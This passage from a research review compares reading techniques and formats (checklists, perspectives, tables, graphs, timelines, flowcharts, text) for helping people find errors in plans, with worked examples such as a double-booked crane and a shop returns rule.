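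Including meetings, the teams spent 132 minutes of combined working time per defect with the checklist and 56 with perspectives. Meetings took 47 and 13 of those minutes, respectively. The researchers had predicted this saving because people who have worked with a document should need less time to explain its defects to one another. The difference in detection was statistically significant, but it comes from only six teams. The published averages exclude two outliers, though including them did not change the conclusions.

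This experiment also shows a weakness of checklists as a record. The researchers had added a box beside each question, and most participants ticked every box. The researchers could tell from test cases and notes that the perspective readers had followed their instructions, but they could not tell from the ticks whether anyone had made the checks. A company that asks employees to tick through a list before they approve an automated plan would have the same problem.

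### Students in Osaka and Brazil

Sabaliauskaite, Matsukawa and colleagues, in *An Experimental Comparison of Checklist-Based Reading and Perspective-Based Reading*, got a different result with 59 third-year students at Osaka University. The students inspected UML designs for a seminar system or a hospital system, with 15 planted defects in each. Twenty-one students used a checklist of 20 questions. The other 38 read as a user, designer or implementer. On average, the checklist group found 70% of the defects and the perspective group found 69%.

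These two percentages seem to have different bases. The checklist readers inspected all the diagrams, while the perspective readers received only those relevant to their role. On average, checklist readers spent 63 minutes, or 6.2 minutes per defect, which implies that each found about ten of the 15 defects. Perspective readers spent 51 minutes, or 10.2 per defect, which implies that each found about five, half as many. The 69% therefore appears to be a share of the defects in the diagrams each reader saw, not of all 15.

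When the researchers combined students into imaginary teams of three, the checklist teams found more errors in 98% of the comparisons for the seminar system and in nearly all of those for the hospital system. The seminar system alone had more than 55 billion comparisons, but they all rearrange the same 30 students, so the number of comparisons adds little certainty.

The Brazilian experiments used versions of NASA's two generic documents, the cash machine and the parking garage. *Data Analysis of the First Two PBR Replications in Readers Project* (Fabbri, Maldonado and colleagues, 2004) reports two runs with 18 undergraduates each. Every student used a checklist first and a perspective later. Individuals found an average of 11.7% of the defects with the checklist and 13.8% with perspectives, but the difference was not statistically significant. The advantage of perspectives for simulated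 teams was not significant in either run. The document made a clearer difference than the method, as students found 15% of the defects in the parking garage requirements and 10% of those in the cash machine requirements.

The totals don't show that the better technique differed by type of error. Fabbri and colleagues counted how often students caught each type, out of all their opportunities to do so. Across both runs and both documents, perspective readers caught omissions 12% of the time and checklist readers 7%. Checklist readers caught more contradictions, 15% against 10%. Practice might explain the difference in omissions, since students used perspectives after checklists, but it cannot easily explain the difference in contradictions.

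This pattern may arise because writing a test or a design exposes missing information, as in the parking example, while a checklist prompts people to compare statements in different places. The researchers did not test these differences for significance and consider their data insufficient for firm conclusions about defect types.

### Why the results conflict

Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich use a simple model to show that reduced overlap does not explain, or at least does not fully explain, why perspective-based reading works. Supporters of the method often give this explanation, arguing that inspectors who look for different things waste less effort finding the same defects.

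Suppose that two checklist readers each have a probability p of finding any given defect. Each of two perspective readers has a higher probability, h, of finding the defects that their role targets and a lower one, l, of finding those that the other role targets. If they work independently, a pair misses a defect only when both members miss it. The perspective pair is therefore better when

(1 − h)(1 − l) < (1 − p)²

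The probability that both readers find a given defect is hl for the perspective readers and p² for the checklist readers. The following table uses p = 0.5 and the three combinations of h and l from Laitenberger and colleagues' simulations.

| Pair | h | l | Defects found by at least one | Defects found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist readers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| Perspectives, broad | 0.8 | 0.46 | 89% | 37% |
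| Perspectives, narrow | 0.8 | 0.12 | 82% | 10% |
| Perspectives, narrow and weak | 0.6 | 0.1 | 64% | 6% |

The best and worst pairs have the most and least overlap, respectively. Dividing the work helps only if each reader gets much better at their own part and does not ignore the rest. Giving a reviewer a narrow role therefore has a drawback, which is greatest when nobody else covers what that reviewer neglects.

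The Osaka experiment came close to the worst case. Seven of the 15 defects were in diagrams that only one member of a perspective team received, so the other two members could not find them (l was zero). If that one reader had a 69% chance of finding a defect, so did the team. Three independent checklist readers who each had a 70% chance would together have about a 97% chance. At Bosch, by contrast, both members of a pair read the same code. The Osaka result is therefore evidence against splitting up a document, and weaker evidence about whether a role helps people read what they are given.

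The quality of the checklist probably matters too. The Bosch checklist was generic, with questions drawn from existing checklists and books on the C programming language rather than from a record of Bosch's own mistakes. The researchers in the UML experiment could not find a suitable checklist, so they wrote one from scratch. The Osaka researchers wrote theirs with the known weaknesses of checklists in mind. A company whose checklist is based on its own past errors might gain less from switching to perspectives than Bosch did.

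It is also unclear how much a checklist improves on unguided reading. Basili and colleagues cite an experiment by Porter and others in which a checklist made no difference, while readers given instructions for finding particular classes of defect did about 35% better. Two later experiments with students did not confirm that advantage. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues cite a compilation of 31 data sets in which checklists did better than both unguided and perspective-based reading. Such compilations compare different people reading different documents, so they cannot establish how much checklists help either.

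Training is another possible reason for the conflict. The Bosch developers learned both methods in a two-and-a-half-day course, while the Osaka students got about 20 minutes of explanation. Experience can also keep reviewers from following the method. At NASA, less experienced developers seemed to follow their assigned perspective more closely, and one experienced developer admitted, "I reverted to what I normally do." At both NASA and in Brazil, years of experience in a role had little relation to how many defects people found.

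Who ran the experiments may also matter. Laitenberger was an author of all three papers that report gains among professionals, and had helped adapt the method to new kinds of document. This does not invalidate the results, but another experiment by the same group would be less convincing than an independent one that used professionals, a good checklist and complete documents for every reader.

Reviewers' sense that they understand a plan is weak evidence that they have found its errors, so it does not resolve the disagreement. Developers at Bosch felt they understood the code better after reading it from a perspective, and they also found more defects. The Osaka students who used perspectives also reported understanding their system better, but their teams found fewer defects.

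All of these comparisons use detection rates. The Osaka researchers left false reports out of their scores. The reanalysis of the NASA data found that false reports increased with the number of pages, and that the effect of reading technique on them varied with experience. Without false alarm rates for each method, we cannot tell how much of the gain at Bosch came from greater sensitivity and how much from a greater willingness to report defects. Inspectors discard false reports in meetings, which reduces the harm from a low threshold for reporting, but a person who approves an automated plan alone has no such meeting.

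### Reading the most important parts first

A count of defects gives a misspelt label the same weight as a garage barrier that never closes. Usage-based reading tries to correct this with use cases ranked by their importance to users. A use case describes how someone does a particular task with the system, such as paying and leaving the garage. Inspectors work through the document by following the use cases, starting with the most important.

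*An experimental comparison of usage-based and checklist-based reading* (2003) reported that usage-based readers were more effective and efficient than checklist readers at finding the faults most critical to users. A replication by Thelin, Andersson and colleagues confirmed this result. The advantage may depend on the document, because Thelin, Erlansson and colleagues found in *Experimentation with usage-based reading* (2003) that the method was no better than a checklist for inspecting requirements.

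An experiment by Thelin, Runeson and Regnell is more relevant to presentation format because it changed only the order of the material. Some of the 27 students received use cases ranked by importance, and the rest received them in random order. Those with the ranked list were significantly more effective and efficient at finding the most critical faults. Together with the NASA developers' better results on the first document of the day, this suggests that people find more of what they read early. It does not show that ranking increases the total number of faults found, because readers may have paid more attention to the top of the list at the expense of the bottom.

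Later experiments complicate the case for making reviewers produce their own material. Thelin, Runeson and colleagues found that usage-based reading was more effective and efficient when the use cases were prepared in advance than when inspectors developed them while reading. Perspective-based reading, however, is based on the idea that writing a test or a manual helps people notice errors. Both could be true if writing improves understanding but uses up time that inspectors could have spent checking. In the same series of experiments, holding a meeting increased the number of faults found but reduced efficiency, a more favourable result for meetings than earlier studies had reported.

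A reviewer needs to see the steps of an automated plan in sequence to notice, for example, that an email with a room number goes out before anyone has booked the room. It may therefore be safer for a designer to apply the finding about order by ranking the questions the reviewer should ask than by moving the steps with the worst consequences to the top. In the lunch example, the first question would be whether the café knows about the nut allergy.

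## Graphs, tables and timelines in the cognitive fit experiments

Unlike inspection researchers, researchers in business computing have often varied the display. They showed people the same numbers as a graph or a table and asked questions about them. By the late 1980s, their results were contradictory.

Wilson and Addo (1994), in *The Joint Effects of Interactions between Data Display and Task Variables*, describe two experiments in which the effect of the format depended on the task conditions. In a hurricane-tracking experiment by Schwartz and Howell, people under time pressure made better decisions with graphs, but the format made no difference when they had enough time. In a production scheduling experiment by Remus, tables worked better with steadier data and graphs with more variable data. Liberatore, Titus and Dixon (1988), in *The Effects of Display Formats on Information Systems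 Design*, found no advantage for graphs among engineering managers at the aircraft maker Lockheed-Georgia. Jarvenpaa and Dickson's 1988 review, *Graphics and managerial decision making*, concluded that experiments only partly supported the common belief that graphs are better than tables.

In 1991, Iris Vessey, a researcher in information systems, proposed that experiments comparing graphs with tables had produced conflicting results because they used different tasks. Her explanation became the theory of cognitive fit.

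### How a display can fit a task

Larkin and Simon had already argued that the same information can be easier to use in one display than in another. Vessey's theory is meant to predict which display will be easier. Christiaens, Wets and Vanthienen (1998) explain the theory in *Developing a Decision Support System Using the Cognitive Fit Approach*. The display and the task both shape the reader's mental representation of the problem. If they emphasise the same kind of information, the reader can use the same mental process for both and go directly to an answer. If they do not, the reader has to translate, for instance by turning the heights of bars into numbers, which takes time and can introduce mistakes.

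The theory divides tasks into symbolic and spatial ones. A symbolic task requires finding exact values, such as the amount withdrawn from a bank account in April. A spatial task requires comparing values or seeing a trend, for example to tell whether withdrawals grew faster than deposits. Tables suit symbolic tasks because they list separate values, while graphs suit spatial tasks because they show how values relate to one another. People can do either type of task with either display, but the theory predicts that they will be slower and less accurate when the display doesn't suit the task.

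Vessey and Galletta tested this with 128 MBA students in *Cognitive Fit* (1991). The students answered symbolic or spatial questions about a year of deposits and withdrawals, shown as a graph or a table. (The review *Decision making with visualizations* reproduces examples of both.) As predicted, the faster format depended on the type of question. Accuracy followed the theory only for symbolic questions. On spatial questions, students were more accurate with tables than with graphs (p < 0.0005), the opposite of what the theory predicted.

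The students also preferred tables to graphs, and symbolic problems to spatial ones. Vessey and Galletta advised designers to choose a format by analysing the task, not by asking managers what they like. Their accuracy results support this advice less well than their speed results, since students answered both types of question more accurately with tables, the format they preferred.

In a 1992 experiment, Coll used similar questions and found that participants made comparisons more accurately with graphs (p < 0.0001), as the theory predicts. Vessey and Galletta had suggested that their spatial questions might have been too easy for graphs to help. Wilson and Addo tested this with 36 business students, who each answered easy and hard questions of both types using tables and bar graphs that showed quantities in 12 periods.

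| Question | Correct with table | Correct with graph | Time with table | Time with graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic, easy: the quantity in one period | 100% | 75% | 6.0 s | 10.2 s |
| Symbolic, hard: the combined quantity in two periods | 86% | 86% | 24.6 s | 20.7 s |
| Spatial, easy: the larger of two periods | 97% | 100% | 6.8 s | 6.5 s |
| Spatial, hard: which of four periods is closest to the midpoint between highest and lowest | 58% | 58% | 36.6 s | 25.9 s |

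A quarter of the students misread a single bar, even though Wilson and Addo accepted any number within 5% of the right one. On the hard spatial question, students with graphs answered almost 11 seconds faster but no more accurately. They were also faster on the hard symbolic question, which contradicts the theory. The effect of format on time depended more on how hard the question was than on whether it was spatial or symbolic. However, there was only one question of each kind, so the wording may have influenced the results.

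### A crane booked twice

Suppose a building site has one crane. The contractor has told the planner that lifting the roof panels takes 150 minutes and that someone must inspect the crane before the first lift. The planner produces this schedule:

| Start | Task | Equipment | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | Unload steel | Crane | 90 |
| 08:00 | Lay bricks | Scaffold | 120 |
| 09:30 | Lift roof panels | Crane | 135 |
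| 10:00 | Fit windows | Scaffold | 120 |
| 11:00 | Lift water tank | Crane | 60 |

Here is the same schedule as a timeline, in which each mark stands for 15 minutes:

```
                         08  09  10  11  12
Crane: unload steel      ======
Crane: lift roof panels        =========
Crane: lift water tank               ====
Scaffold: lay bricks     ========
Scaffold: fit windows            ========
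```

The crane is booked twice from 11:00 to 11:45. The timeline shows this as two overlapping bars. A reader of the table has to find the crane's tasks, add 135 minutes to 09:30, and notice that the result is later than 11:00. A column of end times would make the addition unnecessary, so the difficulty comes partly from this particular table.

The wrong duration is easier to catch in the table, where a reader who remembers the contractor's figure only has to compare 135 with 150. In the timeline, a bar of nine marks looks much like a bar of ten, so the reader has to count the marks and multiply by 15.

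Like the nut allergy in the lunch plan, the crane inspection is missing from every version, so neither display shows that nobody does it. If the planner had left half an hour free for the inspection and then forgotten to enter it, a reader might have wondered about the gap in the timeline. Here the crane starts work at 08:00 and there is no gap.

This is how the theory would apply to plan review, but most of the experiments behind it did not test that task. Participants answered questions about data or made decisions from it, rather than searching for planted errors. People who are given a question know where to look. If they are asked "Is the crane ever double-booked?", they will probably find the overlap in either display, only faster in the timeline. A reviewer has to think of the question or notice the overlap unprompted. A timeline might help more with this than the experiments suggest,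 if overlapping bars attract attention by themselves, but we can't tell whether they do from how fast people answer questions.

### Can anyone judge the fit in advance?

To use the theory, a designer must be able to classify a reviewer's task before seeing which format works better. Researchers disagree about how to classify simple comparisons. Wilson and Addo treated the question of which of two periods has the larger quantity as a spatial task, best served by a graph. Christiaens and colleagues classify comparing two values as a symbolic task, best served by a table. Whichever format works better, one of these classifications makes the result fit the theory.

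Christiaens and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to use the theory at a chemical plant. They interviewed managers of the plant's quality control laboratories and identified about 15 types of decision, such as whether to unload a delivery of raw materials and whether to renegotiate with a supplier whose quality fluctuates. They classified the delivery decision as comparing values and the supplier decision as reading a trend. Classifying the decisions was harder than they had expected, because comparing values includes reading them and complex decisions combine several tasks. They also found that the best display could depend on circumstances such as time pressure.

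Checking the crane schedule is a mixed task too. Finding the double booking involves comparing two times, which is symbolic under one classification, and seeing an overlap, which is spatial under the other. A careful reviewer also checks the durations. The theory gives no reason to use only one display for the whole schedule, and a timeline with the minutes printed on each bar might support both the symbolic and spatial parts of the task.

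Cognitive fit theory is easier to test when the type of task is clear beforehand. In *Using Geographical Information Systems for Decision Making* (1998), Dennis and Carte compared maps with tables. People using maps were faster and more accurate than people using tables when the task depended on which areas were next to each other. On other tasks, people using maps were still faster but less accurate. This may be the most worrying kind of mismatch for plan review, because a reviewer who finishes quickly gets no sign that the display has made them less accurate.

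### Harder tasks and interruptions

In *The Effects of Task Interruption and Information Presentation on Individual Decision Making*, Speier, Valacich and Vessey studied how interruptions affect the choice of format in two experiments with 238 students. In one task, students ranked six possible warehouse sites using five cost estimates for each. Some had to stop four times to answer other questions.

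Choosing a site from cost figures is a complex symbolic task, so tables should help. When students worked undisturbed, their average accuracy score was 0.83 with tables and 0.68 with graphs. When they were interrupted, it was 0.68 with tables and 0.73 with graphs. Speier and colleagues suggest that graphs let people take in information by eye, which may make it easier to resume a task. The format did not significantly affect how long people took.

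A simpler task in the same study used schedules showing the workload of several machines over six months. Speier and colleagues report that tables were better for looking up values in these schedules, but their published averages are hard to reconcile with this. Without interruptions, people took longer with tables (169, probably in seconds) than with graphs (140). People were more accurate with tables only if a more negative score means higher accuracy, which is the opposite of the usual convention.

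In theory, a good match between format and task saves mental effort. Few researchers had measured effort before *Task-Representation Fit's Impact on Cognitive Effort* (Bačić and Henry, 2018), in which 68 participants each did four financial tasks, some with graphs and some with tables, and rated the effort involved. A matching format significantly reduced effort only on the complex tasks, and the reduction was small. For complex spatial tasks, for example, average effort on a seven-point scale was 5.2 with graphs and 5.6 with tables. The p-values for the two complex tasks, 0.034 and 0.031, appear to be one-sided. With two-sided tests, neither would be significant at the usual 5% level.

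People who reported more effort also took longer, but they were not reliably less accurate. An earlier dissertation, *The Role of Cognitive Effort in Decision Performance Using Data Representations* (Bačić, 2014), also used eye tracking to measure effort. Task and format affected eye movements more clearly than people's own ratings, but Bačić still advised caution in assuming that matching the format to the task improves accuracy. Bačić and Henry's review of more than 50 papers reports support for many hypotheses based on cognitive fit theory, but mostly partial or contradictory results for complex tasks.

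The evidence is stronger for speed than for accuracy, which matters for plan review because a reviewer could use the time saved to check the plan again or simply approve it sooner. An experiment that gave everyone a fixed amount of time might show whether faster reading helps people catch more errors, but most of these experiments let people take as long as they wanted.

A bar graph may not be the best format for judgments that depend on all the data together. In *Presentation of Multiattribute Data*, Umanath and Vessey (1991) asked people to predict bankruptcies from several financial measures. People did best with schematic faces, which are drawings whose features vary with the data, and did about as well with graphs as with tables. When the researchers added irrelevant measures, performance fell significantly only with tables. A similar summary might help a reviewer judge whether a plan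 looks sound overall, but a face cannot show which step is wrong.

### Timelines for four unmanned aircraft

Experiments on controlling unmanned aircraft come closer to schedule review, because operators had to spot problems in a timeline and decide whether to change it. Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee report two such experiments in *The Impact of Intelligent Aiding for Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Schedule Management*. Participants supervised four simulated aircraft that attacked targets at set times. They armed and fired the weapons, responded to changes in the mission and answered messages. A coloured timeline showed each aircraft's schedule for the next 15 minutes.

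If two aircraft needed the operator at once, the operator could ask to delay one of the attacks. Commanders almost always granted a request made 15 minutes ahead and never granted one made at the last moment. A delay could solve one conflict but create another, or make the aircraft late for a later target.

The first experiment compared a plain timeline with one that muted the colours around these conflicts to highlight them and recommended which attack to delay. The two groups did about equally well when there were few changes to the mission, but people with the highlights and advice did significantly worse when there were many (p = 0.027). Cummings and Brzezinski (2010), in *Global vs. local decision support for multiple independent UAV schedule management*, add that people with the highlights and advice requested more than twice as many delays as those without automated support.

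Cummings and colleagues think the highlights drew attention to the wrong problem. A conflict meant only that the operator might be too busy later, whereas a late arrival meant a missed target unless the operator acted. The timeline showed late arrivals much less conspicuously than conflicts. Operators kept trying to remove future conflicts and neglected what the aircraft were doing at the time.

This is weak evidence against highlighting in general. *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* reports that the 12 participants were divided among four versions of the display, so the comparison probably involved only three people per version. The better-supported group received advice as well as highlights, and either could have caused the extra requests. The performance score in the 2010 paper also deducted points for excessive requests. If the first experiment used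 the same scoring, as the researchers' descriptions suggest, this penalty accounted for part of the measured harm.

The second experiment had 15 new participants and replaced the strong highlighting with a dashed outline. One group had only this timeline. The other two also had a small star-shaped figure for each aircraft, which grew triangles to represent late arrivals and conflicts. Operators could tick a box to see what would happen if they delayed an attack. The local version showed the effect on that aircraft alone, while the global version showed the effects on all four. The global version seems more useful because delaying one attack can cause a conflict with another aircraft.

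Operators with the local version scored significantly higher than those with the plain timeline (p = 0.009) or the global version (p = 0.004). The global version was no better than the plain timeline (p = 0.903). Its users had to check up to four figures to judge one change, and they switched boxes on and off about twice as often as users of the local version (18.2 times on average versus 8.7). Under time pressure, operators apparently benefited more from an incomplete answer they could understand quickly than from a fuller one.

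However, less information was not always better. Cummings and Brzezinski report that a later, simpler display showed only late arrivals, as bars, because the best operators had concentrated on those. People still did better with the local star, which also showed conflicts.

These experiments scored how well people carried out a whole mission, not how many planted errors they found in a schedule. But they suggest a risk for the building site. If a program highlighted the crane's double booking, a manager might move the water tank to the afternoon, assume the schedule was now correct, and never check the 135 minutes or ask who inspects the crane.

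## Flowcharts and text for following programs and procedures

The schedules in the cognitive fit experiments had no branches, because every task was going to happen. But many plans contain conditions, such as "if the café is closed, order from the bakery". A reviewer has to check what would happen in several situations, most of which may never arise. Designers often draw such rules as flowcharts, in which boxes hold questions or steps and arrows show what comes next. Experimenters have compared flowcharts with text since at least the 1970s, mostly with programmers and students. Most experimenters measured how well people understood a correct program or procedure, and only a few asked people to find errors.

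### One rule in five forms

Suppose a shop wants a program to handle returned goods, and the manager has to approve this rule first:

> If the customer has a receipt, refund an unopened item, exchange an opened item that is faulty, and refuse any other opened item. If the customer has no receipt, exchange an unopened item and refuse an opened one.

Here is the rule as indented text:

```
if receipt:
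    if unopened: refund
    if opened:
        if faulty: exchange
        if not faulty: refuse
if no receipt:
    if unopened: exchange
    if opened: refuse
```

As a decision table:

| Receipt? | Opened? | Faulty? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Either | Refund |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Exchange |
| Yes | Yes | No | Refuse |
| No | No | Either | Exchange |
| No | Yes | Either | Refuse |

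And as a flowchart:

```
Receipt? --yes--> Opened? --no---> REFUND
   |                 |
   |                yes
   |                 v
   |              Faulty? --yes--> EXCHANGE
   |                 |
   |                no
   |                 v
   |              REFUSE
  no
   v
Opened? --no---> EXCHANGE
   |
  yes
   v
REFUSE
```

The manager might ask what happens to a customer who has a receipt and has opened a kettle that works. In the flowchart, the manager follows the arrows for yes, yes and no, and reaches a refusal. The indented text has the same steps. In the table, the manager looks for the row that matches all three facts. The prose is easier to misread because its second sentence applies only to customers with a receipt. A reader who misses this would expect the shop to exchange a faulty, opened kettle for a customer without a receipt.

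The manager might also ask which customers get an exchange. There are two kinds: those with a receipt and a faulty, opened item, and those with an unopened item and no receipt. The table makes this fairly easy, since the manager can look down the last column and read across. In the flowchart, the manager has to find both "exchange" boxes and follow the arrows backwards, and anyone who stops at the first box gets half the answer. A fifth form, which puts the action first, suits this question best:

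```
Refund:    if receipt and unopened
Exchange:  if (receipt and opened and faulty)
           or (no receipt and unopened)
Refuse:    if (receipt and opened and not faulty)
           or (no receipt and opened)
```

Psychologists of programming call the question about the kettle a forward question, because it goes from conditions to an action, and the question about exchanges a backward one. *Cognitive Factors in Programming with Diagrams*, a review by Blackwell, Whitley and colleagues, describes Gilmore and Green's match-mismatch hypothesis that people solve a problem better when the notation has the same structure as the problem. The first evidence was that "if-then-else" text, like the indented version above, helped with forward questions and action-first text helped with backward ones. Chattratichart and Kuljis (2001) later found the same pattern in graphical programs whose arrows show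 the order of steps.

The hypothesis resembles cognitive fit, but its categories are easier to apply. A manager reviewing the returns rule needs to answer both kinds of question. The manager works forward to test the rule on a typical customer, and backward from "refuse" to find out whether the shop will ever turn away somebody with a good claim.

In 1973, the psychologists Patricia Wright and Fraser Reid compared four ways of stating rules with several conditions: official-sounding prose, short sentences, a table and a flowchart. People answered most slowly and least accurately when they used the official-sounding prose. The best of the other three formats depended on how hard the problem was and whether people had to answer from memory.

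### Two experiments that disagree

The best-known evidence against flowcharts comes from five experiments by Shneiderman, Mayer and colleagues (1977). *Experimental investigations of the utility of detailed flowcharts in programming* reported no statistically significant difference between people who had detailed flowcharts and people who did not. *Structured flowcharts outperform pseudocode* (Scanlan, 1989) reported a large advantage for structured flowcharts over pseudocode. Pseudocode describes a program in a mixture of English and programming terms, much like the indented text above. A structured flowchart uses only a few standard patterns, so its arrows cannot jump to arbitrary places.

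| | Shneiderman and colleagues | Scanlan |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Undergraduates who programmed in Fortran | Programming students |
| Tasks | Write, understand, debug and modify programs | Answer questions about conditional rules |
| Role of the flowchart | An addition to the program, except in the writing task | An alternative to pseudocode |
| Result | No significant difference | Flowcharts quicker to understand, with more accurate answers |

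Scanlan noticed that students in a data structures course overwhelmingly preferred flowcharts, and wanted to know whether they also understood them better. The experiment used three algorithms of increasing complexity. Scanlan predicted that with flowcharts, students would make fewer errors, understand the algorithm faster, look back at it less often, answer questions faster and feel more confident. The results strongly favoured flowcharts, even for the simplest algorithm. According to the blog Modeling Languages, the gap in the time students spent looking at an algorithm grew with its complexity.

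The two results are compatible if a flowchart helps people who would otherwise have to work out the branches from text but adds little for people who already have a readable program. Shneiderman (1982), in *Control Flow and Data Structure Documentation*, explains that the flowcharts in the earlier experiments had about one box for each program statement. They were longer than the programs and left out some of what the programs contained, such as the comments, so students who already had the program gained little from them.

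The tasks also differed. Ranger (1990), in *Comments, with reply, on 'Structured flowcharts outperform pseudocode'*, objected that Scanlan's algorithms contained no loops and so represented only a limited part of real programs. According to Blackwell and colleagues, Scanlan asked students which conditions would trigger a given action. Such questions require reasoning backward from action to conditions, but nested pseudocode and flowcharts both run forward, so the match-mismatch hypothesis does not explain why students did better with flowcharts. Seeing the branches may have helped students trace them in either direction.

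Scanlan suspected that flaws in earlier research had hidden the advantage of flowcharts. They may have, but five experiments showed no clear benefit, so a large benefit is unlikely for students who also have the program.

### Wording, layout and content

A flowchart usually differs from a paragraph in both wording and layout. An experiment by Curtis and others, which Blackwell and colleagues summarise, tested the two separately. Professional Fortran programmers worked from descriptions in nine formats, which combined three kinds of wording (ordinary prose, a restricted set of terms, or symbols) with three layouts (a sequence, a branching layout, or a hierarchy). Prose was the least effective wording for most tasks, while restricted terms and symbols were almost equally good. Layout had only small effects. Branching layouts helped in some tasks that depended on the order of steps, but restricted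 terms in plain sequence were as good or better for most tasks. A company that plans to replace a wordy plan with a flowchart might therefore get much of the benefit by shortening the sentences instead.

Shneiderman's 1982 paper suggests that content can matter more than format. It describes two experiments with a 223-line program for keeping lists of items. In the first, 57 undergraduates answered 15 questions about the program with its code in front of them. A third also received pseudocode, another third received a diagram of how the program stored its data, and the rest received no extra help. Students with the diagram scored significantly higher than both other groups (p < 0.01), which did not differ significantly from each other. The experimenters left out three students who had finished fewer than seven questions. Two of them were from the diagram group, so leaving them out may have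 raised that group's average.

The diagram in the first experiment could have helped more because it was a picture or because it described the data. The second experiment presented information about the data and about the order of steps, each as text and as graphics. Information about the data helped more in either format. Presumably students could work out the order of steps from the program but had more trouble seeing how the data fitted together.

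In the first experiment, only a few students used the extra sheets until the experimenters reminded them. A reviewer at work may not get a reminder.

### Diagrams that took twice as long to read

LabVIEW is a visual programming language in which scientists and engineers build programs by connecting symbols with wires. In 1991, Green, Petre and Bellamy tested two of the ways it shows conditions, and Green and Petre reported further results in 1992. In the "gates" form, wires run from the conditions on the left, through symbols for "and", "or" and "not", to the outcomes on the right. The "boxes" form puts each condition in a box with a true-or-false switch. Only one combination of switch settings is visible at a time, so the reader must click the switches to see the others.

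The original participants were five people with at least six months' experience of LabVIEW. They answered forward and backward questions about rules in the two diagram forms and in two forms of text, one nested and one that put the action first. Participants took about twice as long to answer with the diagrams as with text. Matching the notation to the direction of the question helped, but less than the researchers expected. They made few errors, so the result mainly concerns speed.

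Green and Petre also tested electronics designers, who knew circuit diagrams well. According to *When Visual Programs are Harder to Read than Textual Programs*, Arab's (2017) slides on the 1992 paper, participants in another task judged whether two programs were the same, and were fastest with two texts and slowest with two diagrams. Green and Petre attributed the delay to "knots" in the diagrams, where the structure becomes tangled and hard to scan. On their account, a notation helps with the questions it makes easy to trace, and a diagram has no advantage if readers keep losing the line they are following.

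Kiper, Auernheimer and Ames (1997), in *Visual Depiction of Decision Statements*, repeated the test with nine programmers who had little or no experience of LabVIEW. Average times were 57 seconds with action-first text, 67 with nested text, 107 with boxes and 193 with gates. They excluded a tenth programmer who had particular trouble with the diagrams, so the true gap between text and diagrams may be larger.

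Kiper and colleagues then changed the gates form so that clicking on a condition or an outcome highlighted the wires connected to it. A new group of nine programmers averaged 92 seconds with this version, less than half the original time. The new group was also faster with the other forms, but the improvement remained significant after the researchers adjusted for this. Tracing the wires therefore accounted for much of the delay. Text was still faster, including for engineers and other technical staff who did not program, although diagrams slowed them down less than they slowed programmers.

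### What training changes

Green and Petre thought that reading diagrams was a learned skill. Blackwell and colleagues describe observations in which experienced electronics designers used the grouping of symbols on the page as a clue to what belonged together. LabVIEW novices seemed unaware of it and sometimes changed strategy in the middle of a task.

*Making Sense of Business Process Descriptions* (Ottensooser, Fekete and colleagues, 2012) tested training on a larger scale, with 196 university students. The material described how a financial company runs its projects. One version used Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN), a kind of flowchart with a separate lane for each person or team. The other used use cases, which list the steps in numbered sentences and put the exceptions underneath. The researchers checked that both versions contained the same information.

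The 155 students in Eindhoven and Berlin had learned to read process diagrams, while the 41 in Sydney had not. Everyone answered the same six multiple-choice questions before seeing the process, after reading one version and again after reading the other. The table shows the average change in the number of correct answers.

| Students | Text first | Then diagrams | Diagrams first | Then text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
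| Eindhoven (trained) | +0.95 | +0.43 | +1.45 | −0.18 |
| Berlin (trained) | +1.15 | +0.08 | +1.08 | −0.31 |
| Sydney (untrained) | +0.82 | +0.87 | +0.42 | +0.06 |

Trained students learned from either version. Untrained students improved significantly after reading the text (p = 0.005) but not the diagrams (p = 0.15). This is weak evidence that text works better for them, because the direct comparison between text and diagrams was not significant (p = 0.24) and only 19 untrained students saw the diagrams first. The Sydney students also came from many different courses and were paid to take part, so training was not the only difference between the groups.

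The order in which people saw the versions had a clearer effect. Diagrams helped people who had already read the text, but text did not reliably help people who had already seen the diagrams. Both groups had the same amount of practice with the questions, so practice cannot explain the difference. Ottensooser and colleagues recommend presenting the text first and the diagrams second. Even after both versions, however, average scores were between about 2.5 and 3.6 out of six. A reviewer who understood so little of a plan would struggle to judge whether to approve it.

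### Finding errors in diagrams

A reader can understand a procedure without noticing that it is wrong. If the returns rule called for exchanging an item that company policy requires the shop to repair, a manager could trace every branch correctly and still miss the mistake. Experiments in which people look for errors are therefore closer to plan review than experiments in which they trace a procedure, and the results of the two sometimes differ.

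In *Advantages of a Visual Representation for Computer Programming*, Whitley, Novick and Fisher (2001) gave 15 computer science students LabVIEW diagrams and 16 others an equivalent text. After a 90-minute lecture, the students solved three kinds of problem. They worked out what a program would produce, decided which operations could run in which order, and compared a program with a written specification to find a single error.

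Students with diagrams were about as accurate as students with text at working out what a program would produce, and they were slower, so an experiment that tested only this task would have favoured text. But the students with diagrams were faster and more accurate at finding errors and at judging the order of operations.

This result seems to contradict Green and Petre's, but the two studies used different kinds of text. Whitley and colleagues' text, like their diagrams, described how data moved through the program. Students could not rely on their experience of ordinary "if" statements, which may have removed an advantage that text usually has. Unlike most plan reviewers, the students also knew that there was an error to find.

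In *Describing Business Processes with Use Cases* (Nawrocki, Nedza and colleagues, 2006), by contrast, students who reviewed written use cases found, on average, a significantly larger share of the serious defects than students who reviewed business process diagrams. The 41 participants were master's students in software engineering or business administration at Poznan University of Technology. After a lecture and two practice sessions on the notation they would use, 24 looked for planted defects in BPMN diagrams and 17 in use cases. The documents described how to manage a project.

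But the researchers scored each group on the defects in its own version, and the two sets of defects may not have been equally hard to find. The paper's examples of serious defects include a logical error in a diagram and an inconsistency between use cases. If the errors in the diagrams were subtler, text would have seemed more effective than it was.

In a second experiment, students had an hour to check either use cases alone or use cases with BPMN diagrams. Those with only text found 33% of the defects, and those with both found 44%, again a significant difference. Together with Ottensooser's results, this is the best evidence in favour of adding a diagram to a written plan. (The group sizes are uncertain, since the paper describes these as the same 41 students but lists 47.)

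The two versions may also have helped because students could compare them and notice a defect that appeared in only one. An AI assistant that writes a plan and then draws it would probably put the same mistake in both, so reviewers might gain less. Nawrocki and colleagues counted only the defects that students found, so we cannot tell whether the extra diagrams led to more false alarms.

### Missing branches in a tidy diagram

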